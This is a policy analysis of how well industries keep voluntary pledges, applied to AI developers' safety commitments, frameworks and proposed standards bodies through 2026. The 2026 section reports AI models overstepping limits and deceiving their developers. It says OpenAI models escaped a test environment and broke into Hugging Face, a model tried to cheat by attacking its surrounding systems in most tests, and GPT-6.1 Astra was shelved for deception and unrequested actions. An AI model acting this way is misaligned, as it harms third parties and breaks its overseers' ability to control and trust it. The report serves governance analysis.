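Companies can also face penalties from the businesses they depend on. In December 2020 *The New York Times* reported that the pornography site Pornhub was hosting videos of rape and child abuse. Visa and Mastercard said they would stop processing its payments. Within a week Pornhub limited uploads to verified users and removed almost 9 million of its 13.5 million videos. US senators had proposed a new law the day after the article, so pressure from the card companies may not fully explain the changes, but it gave the site an immediate financial reason to act.

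The chemical industry has tried something similar on a smaller scale. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes a code for American chemical distributors under which members are to stop selling to customers whose practices conflict with it. Losing a supplier can hurt a company more than leaving a trade association, but antitrust law may limit how far competitors can organize such a boycott.

### Which features have the strongest evidence

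**A public authority able and willing to act** is the factor with the broadest support. It appears in the comparisons of salt, milk drinks and advertising networks, in Short and Toffel's study of individual plants, and in Coglianese and Nash's review. Few of these studies can rule out every other explanation, but they cover different industries and use different methods. The threat of action has to be believable and reach the individual firm. The SEC had formal influence over the investment banks but made little use of it.

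The second feature is **independent checking with consequences**. The Gujarat experiment, which supports it, is better designed than any study behind the first feature, but it is a single experiment in a mandatory system. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of certification on accidents under Responsible Care. But member companies paid the Responsible Care auditors mainly to certify management systems, while the Gujarat auditors measured pollution against a legal limit. That probably explains much of the difference in results, although no study has tested both kinds of audit in the same industry.

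There is consistent but less direct evidence that firms keep their promises when **doing so benefits them**. This would fit the contrast between accidents and emissions under Responsible Care, and the nuclear utilities' interest in avoiding shutdowns. The benefit has to go specifically to the firm that keeps its promise. The improved reputation that Barnett and King measured doesn't meet this condition, because it also helped non-members.

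A specific promise is easier to check and harder to evade, but there is little evidence in these cases that precision alone changes behavior. Britain's sugar target for food was clear, yet companies largely missed it. American food advertisers improved only after they adopted stricter common standards, which suggests that how demanding a pledge is matters as much as how precise it is.

**Penalties imposed by the industry itself** are less well supported by evidence than their reputation suggests. King puts direct sanctions first among the conditions for success, ahead of impartial checking and a forum for revising the rules. But he also counts pressure from campaign groups and the threat of regulation as ways to discipline members, so he disagrees with this ranking less than his order suggests. A voluntary association, unlike FINRA, has limited power over a company that can leave. Nash writes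 that the chemical association began identifying lagging members to one of its committees in 1996, and that some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

**A small number of similar firms** has the weakest support as a separate feature. INPO is the usual example, and small groups do monitor each other more easily. But they can also cooperate more easily against the public, as the LIBOR banks and Nasdaq dealers did. Lenox suggests that if outsiders can tell good performers from bad ones, they can put pressure on particular companies, and firms have less need to protect a shared reputation. Publishing reliable results for every company could therefore give a large industry some of the advantages of a small one.

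### Cases that do not fit neatly

Accidents appear to have fallen under Responsible Care before it had outside audits or serious penalties (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). If so, punishment is not always necessary for a pledge to work. Preventing accidents already made financial sense for firms, so the result supports the view that private benefit matters more than industry penalties. It is less useful for deciding when to accept a pledge, because governments usually want firms to do things that cost them money.

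Regulated markets have also failed. A statute doesn't guarantee honest information or a regulator willing to use it. Washington Mutual was a federally supervised bank, and European carmakers exploited a weak laboratory test even more after their pledge became law. The old audit system in Gujarat is perhaps the clearest example, because it combined a legal duty, severe penalties and outside auditors, and still produced false reports.

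These failures weaken the case for treating law and self-regulation as simple opposites. They fit the ranking if the first feature means a public authority that watches and acts, not merely one that exists. But if every failed regulator counts as unwilling to act, no failure could count against the claim. A fair test would measure a regulator's inspections and penalties before the outcome is known, as Short and Toffel did with regulatory surveillance.

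### Why the ranking could be wrong

The table has only 16 rows, and they are not fully independent. Four involve British food and drink policy, and many companies took part in more than one program. Six features that are either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table.

The features also tend to occur together. Nuclear power had nearly all of them, so any one could explain much of INPO's success, or they might work only in combination. Cusumano and colleagues use the same comparison between INPO and Responsible Care as evidence for the importance of small industries with similar firms, but it is equally good evidence for the importance of a strong regulator.

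Famous failures are probably overrepresented in the record. A financial crisis or a price-fixing scandal leads to official investigations and extensive evidence, while researchers may never study a modest promise that companies quietly keep. There is also some bias in the other direction, because industries publish their own success stories and many weak programs disappear before anyone evaluates them. The record is therefore a poor guide to how often pledges fail, but it is more useful for comparing what happened when a government changed the pressure on a particular group of companies or when someone changed who paid the auditors.

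## What AI developers have promised since 2023, and what they did

Most of the industries described so far made their pledges long enough ago for researchers to measure the results. AI developers made their first joint pledge on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

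The U.S. government had no law written for advanced AI to give up, and Congress was not close to passing one. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, describes a bill two senators had proposed to examine whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. The Biden administration was also preparing an executive order, which the president signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the companies' commitments stayed in place.

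### The White House commitments

The table lists the eight commitments and the average score Wang and colleagues later gave the 16 signers on each. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using staff and outside experts | 35% |
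| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help people recognize AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Apply AI to major problems and educate the public | 35% |

A few of these promises involved something an outsider could look for, such as a reward program for reporting flaws. Others, such as "protecting children," could mean almost anything, and none of them specified how much effort would be enough. Companies promised to test their models, but they did not promise to hold back a model that did badly. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments did not set out how test results would affect release decisions.

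The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a new model about as capable as GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its pledge. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### How the companies scored

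Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them and settled the rest with their colleagues.

One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Anthropic described speeding up safety work as a company goal, but the researchers found no evidence that it had empowered a particular team, so it scored zero.

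The companies averaged 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the first group's two-month head start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap a selection effect. Selection could also explain why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, took the top six places, since they were also among the largest companies with the most safety staff.

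Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but several of them mostly did not develop their own models, and Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced ones. By contrast, companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the commitment on labeling them, which helps explain its 92 percent average. The 17 percent average for weights is slightly uncertain because it includes a zero for Palantir, while one of the study's tables gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 percent.

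The study measures disclosure, so a company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it counts as having failed. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. Low security scores don't show that security was poor, because a company may have good reason not to publish details that could help a thief steal its model weights.

The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, reported that OpenAI's reward program excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have changed the program in the meantime, or the researchers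 may have applied a lower standard.

The scores also cannot show what the pledge changed, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. For example, all 16 companies published information about what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. The European Union was then completing its AI Act, and California's legislature was considering a safety-testing bill that the governor vetoed that September.

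The Seoul pledge was more demanding than the White House one. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks.

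However, each company chose its own thresholds, much as American food companies had at first written their own definitions of "healthier." A company could keep the pledge by setting a threshold its models were unlikely to reach, or one so vague that nobody could tell when a model had crossed it.

At least nine of the 16 original signers eventually published a framework of some kind, though not all of them had a final version by the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, lists nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds, eight of which were original signers: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere, another signer, published a framework that focused on risks in particular fields. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months, but did not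 do so until August.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on a wider range of evidence. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. The grades reflect the experts' views of what a responsible developer should do, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke a promise.

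### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before companies were asked for one at Seoul. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In these frameworks, the companies promise to introduce certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as cyberattacks until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Everyone who decides whether a model is safe enough works for OpenAI or sits on its board. A group of leaders recommends what to do, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

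There is some evidence that frameworks affect what companies do. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these on for its most capable models in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway, but the policy gave its staff a specific standard to meet before a launch.

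State laws and European rules have since turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how it meets those duties and kept its voluntary framework for practices that go beyond them.

### Late reports and rushed tests

Clear breaches are hard to find, largely because the promises were loosely worded. The commitment to publish safety information is the easiest to check, and companies have sometimes published late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. This was defensible given the scope of the White House commitments, but many customers were about to use the model. xAI, which had signed only the Seoul pledge, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report about six weeks later.

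Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024. An insider said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process." OpenAI had promised to test the model and did so. The pledge set no minimum time for testing, so the insider could not point to a term that the company had broken.

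Microsoft and Meta came closer to a breach. The White House commitments specifically mentioned testing whether models could copy themselves, and Transformer reported that neither company appeared to do this. Meta replied that it tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks independently, an ability a model might need to copy itself.

### Rewriting a pledge before it binds

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that applies if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its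 safety requirements* (2025).

The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If a careful developer holds back while a careless one goes ahead, the public faces the danger anyway and the careful developer loses influence. But if five companies each promise to keep their safeguards only as long as the other four do, the first to drop its safeguards releases all the others, so the group's promise depends on its least careful member.

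Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026. Its original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the stricter measures in the second category.

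Anthropic first explained that it is hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were low-risk, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

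Anthropic also said that the US government had moved slowly on AI safety, and that one company might not be able to achieve the highest levels of protection alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible." Anthropic said that keeping the old structure and writing easy requirements for the higher levels would have undermined the policy's intent. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also mentioned "heightened competition."

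The security argument is the strongest of these, because a promise that can't be kept doesn't protect anyone. Uncertainty about thresholds is a weaker reason for giving up the pause. Anthropic says it had already handled unclear results by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. Competition explains why pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but the original promise mattered because it committed the company to pausing despite that disadvantage.

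People close to Anthropic disagreed about how firm the promise had been. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change wrote that the written policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. The insider conceded that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. A critic who replied on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said that the policy did bind the company.

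The new policy requires Anthropic to publish more, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding," and grades its own progress toward them. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks but have fewer promises to hold Anthropic to.

Anthropic changed the policy before any model had triggered the pause, so it did not break the commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely and disliked the change, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that dropping a commitment openly is better than silently breaking it later. He is right, because an open change gives governments and competitors time to respond. But the result is much the same for anyone who was counting on the pause. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul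 commitments, which include a similar promise about models whose risks a company cannot control, and changing its own policy did not cancel that promise.

On November 18, 2026, nine months after the change, signers of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the removal of the commitment to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signers, according to the organizers' newsletter, *AISN #86*. The number of signatures shows how widely people distrusted Anthropic's promises, but not whether its models were more dangerous than those of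 its competitors.

### Slowing down at a cost

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both moved more slowly on some models than they could have. In July, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved security.

In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI slowed parts of Astra's development while it continued testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer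 had publicly slowed a model's development specifically because of cyber risks.

By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company changed. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

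This is the best example so far of a developer following a frontier safety framework when it was inconvenient. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and the company began adding them before it was certain that the model had reached that level, a kind of uncertainty that Anthropic had found difficult to handle. But the break-in at Hugging Face had also given OpenAI reasons to improve security, so the framework may not fully explain the safeguards. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month.

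OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked for without checking with them.

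When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a product that people in the industry expected to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The loss was limited because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving the model was also partly in OpenAI's own interest, since a deceptive model could have driven away business customers.

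Outsiders also had little information for assessing the decision. OpenAI confirmed it only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, and based it on the company's own judgment of the model's behavior, which is harder to check than a published threshold. The case shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release, but not how bad the results have to be to stop one.

Anthropic's delay came two months later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, 2026, that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted time to improve the security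 of its weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and no incident had prompted the delay.

No pledge required the delay. In February, Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause, so it was acting on a higher standard it had only recently set for itself. The delay shows that a company can drop a promise and still do some of what it had promised. But Anthropic also chose how long to wait and how much improvement was enough, and it could decide differently next time.

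Earlier in the fall, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, which could help outsiders check such claims. Amodei reports that the evaluators have started. With that much access, they should be able to see whether a training run has stopped, and to tell outsiders if they are free to publish what they find.

Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days.

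The pause could hurt Anthropic a lot while barely slowing the field, because other developers kept training their models and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The estimate depends on the assumptions of a model of AI progress, and it leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for the delay. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the next model's weights, they could be worth far more than two or three days. But one company's restraint seems to do very little to delay dangerous capabilities unless its competitors slow down too.

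## Whether AI developers' self-governance would be honored

If one company's delay achieves little by itself, the leading developers need a way to slow down together. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. The body would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown among their developers if the danger became serious enough.

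### From a federal watchdog to an industry body

Under the proposal, a model would count as frontier if it scored above certain thresholds on tests that the body chose. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The industry would pay most of the cost, and the federal government would oversee the body. The arrangement would therefore begin as a pledge and become co-regulation only if the tests became mandatory.

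The Trump administration considered a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for a watchdog that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's version. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026), and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

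On September 24, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead with an AI safety group without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. This could be valuable because most of those promises are worded so loosely that it is very hard for a company to violate them.

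The companies had not settled who would have to join, or whether the Standards Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. The companies also had not set out any enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The candidates discussed for the leadership include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, though the group had not yet approached all of the candidates.

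### The September accord and its deadlines

Five days after that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement at the White House. They promised internal controls, staff with enough authority to oversee them, independent audits, and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

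The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed to some with the White House's AI task force, chaired by former SEC head Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The audit itself has no deadline.

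Developers have been signing other promises at the same time. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined a French initiative and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the initiative lacked effective enforcement. In December, several of the same companies agreed to ten British principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

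### What the law can already enforce

In other industries, the factor with the broadest support for explaining whether companies kept their pledges was a public authority able and willing to act. AI developers face several such authorities, with quite different powers.

| Measure | What it makes enforceable | From when |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework and following it; reporting critical incidents within 15 days; protecting whistleblowers | January 2026 |
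| New York's RAISE Act | Publishing a safety framework; reporting critical incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| FTC's deception authority | Public promises specific enough to mislead consumers | Already in force |
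| Informal US review before release | No published standard | Since June 2026 |

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. Almost none of the pledges in other industries had this kind of enforcement behind them. But a company can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore again drop its commitment to pause.

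The fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the same maximum for a first violation in New York. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in under 11 minutes. European fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but a company that refuses the code is still bound by the Act. The EU's 2022 disinformation code, by contrast, had no penalty for leaving when Twitter withdrew in 2023.

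In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information on possible consumer protection violations, including documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The inquiry does not yet enforce any pledge. It could end in an order like Facebook's, which would let the agency fine a company for a later breach, though in Facebook's case the fine took eight years.

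The federal government's most forceful actions did not rest on any pledge. In June it used export controls against Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its two best models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a new model at the government's request. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) calls these actions "improvised regulation." *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that they amount to licensing in practice.

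These interventions make the threat of government action believable, but they do little to make companies keep particular promises. A developer that doesn't know what will trigger an intervention cannot avoid one by following its own framework. Both companies also called the government's demands excessive. The government also has few people who could set clearer expectations. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

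Overall, AI developers have a stronger backstop than data brokers or British food companies had. But its American parts mostly enforce disclosure and each company's voluntary promises, and none sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

### Auditors whom the companies choose

Independent checking ranked second, and the accord will soon test it. The companies will hire their own auditors, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. The Standards Authority could certify the auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and they still produced many false reports.

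Like the auditors of Responsible Care, an AI auditor could confirm that a company has the right procedures without finding out whether they work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model, difficulties that chemical plants did not pose.

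Each AI company currently decides whether outsiders can see its models, and grants access one release at a time under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's arrangement, which lets evaluators work inside the company, is better, but Anthropic could end it.

### The price of keeping a promise in a race

Firms keep promises more readily when doing so benefits them, as some AI safety work does. Developers want to protect their model weights from theft, and business customers want a model that does what they ask. The risk of lawsuits may give developers another reason to keep their promises. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders about "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

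A developer may have a strong financial reason not to hold back a finished model. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model on time would break the developer's framework, but a six-week delay would lose it $600 million in sales. A $1 million fine would make no difference, even if it were certain. A $1.5 billion fine would outweigh the gain if the developer had more than a 40 percent chance of paying it. The company's reputation and its employees' opinions would also count. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can accept such a loss, at least when it already has a recent model on sale.

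The race also makes the burden of keeping a pledge unpredictable, because that burden depends on competitors. A chemical company could estimate in advance what a filter would cost, but an AI developer that promises to pause can't know whether it will be a month ahead of its rivals or a month behind when the time comes.

### A small industry with loose promises

The frameworks are more specific than the 2023 commitments, but the companies still choose their own thresholds and decide when a model has reached them. The December deadlines are easy to check but also easy to meet, since a company can hire an auditor quickly.

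Penalties within the industry barely exist. The Standards Authority might expel a member or refuse to certify it, but unless the law required certification, the company could go on selling its models. Suppliers and customers could penalize a developer more severely. If cloud providers, insurers or large corporate buyers insisted on certification, losing it would hurt the developer immediately, much as losing Visa and Mastercard hurt Pornhub. None of the reported plans includes such a requirement.

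The small number of firms helps in one respect, because the others would quickly notice if Google or OpenAI released a dangerous model. Officials also seem to treat the leading developers as a group. The break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models, but the safety push that followed led to an accord for six companies.

Still, AI developers share the damage from a scandal less fully than nuclear utilities did, because the utilities mostly did not compete for customers. After a scandal at OpenAI, some customers would move to Anthropic or Google. A catastrophe would probably damage the whole industry, but fear of something that has not happened yet is a weak reason to report a competitor, especially one that could report you.

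### Companies outside the group

李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the Standards Authority's first round of evaluations. They could come under its standards later if their models crossed its thresholds, but nobody has explained what would oblige them to cooperate. Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not.

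Chinese developers are harder to include. Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models from any country, open or closed. A US law could require this of companies that sell to Americans, but it would work less well for open-weight models, because no regulator can recall weights once a developer has posted them online.

The writer Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed ones. This limits what restraint by American companies can achieve. If they withhold a dangerous ability for three months, software makers can use that time to fix the flaws it could exploit, but afterward a similar ability may be available to anyone. A longer slowdown would require Chinese developers to take part, or a much wider gap between open and closed models.

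A developer that never signed a pledge could also lead signatories to weaken theirs, because of the clause OpenAI added to its framework in 2025.

### Trading state laws for a federal one

The most consequential bargain now under discussion is federal override, a US law that displaces state laws on the same subject. Override would displace existing laws, whereas in most of the earlier cases governments gave up only laws they might have passed.

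There is a good argument for replacing state AI rules with a federal system, because frontier models are sold nationwide, their main dangers concern national security, and state officials cannot see classified evidence about them. According to Axios, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want one American system instead of a patchwork of state rules. A federal regulator with the power to block a dangerous model could protect people better than three states that mainly require companies to publish documents.

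The outcome therefore depends on what replaces the state laws. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's article that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have overridden some state laws. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

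Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. That may well be true, since such a clause is hard to draft narrowly. But Anthropic did not say which state duties would survive, and it did not address the test for blocking a model. Proof of an imminent catastrophe will rarely exist before a release, and for an open-weight model a court order afterward would come too late.

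Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reviewed three major proposals to regulate frontier AI and found that none would override stronger state laws. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start. If a bill with that timetable also canceled state laws on the day it passed, developers would go 18 months without the state laws or most of the federal measures.

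Even a short gap could do lasting damage to the pledges. California's law is the main reason an American developer has to follow its own framework. Without it, the companies would return to their position in 2025, except that they could now cite a federal law when anyone asked for more. The derivatives dealers were in a similar position after 2000. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes one protection against this, a rule that federal standards can never fall below a level already set.

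### Who should write the standards?

Supporters of an industry body point out that most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that the tests need chips few public agencies can afford. Hassabis expects the tests to need updating perhaps every quarter, much faster than Congress or a normal rulemaking could manage. With Congress at an impasse and Trump opposed to federal legislation, the realistic alternative to an industry body this winter may be no common standard. If the government later made testing compulsory, it would inherit tests that already worked.

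Critics answer that companies that could benefit from weak rules should not write them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says developers have already backslid on their safety commitments and concludes that the government must set mandatory standards. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, calls for legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making these choices in private, and cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favored immediate federal regulation.

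The history of stockbroking offers some evidence for both sides. FINRA is funded by the industry and punishes hundreds of people a year, but it does so with powers that come from the law. The Standards Authority would copy the industry-controlled part of this arrangement without the legal powers that made it effective.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, worries that an industry standards body would have too much power. He accuses the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. Gomez competes with these companies, but his fear is reasonable because NASD's dealers used its membership process against small-order brokers.

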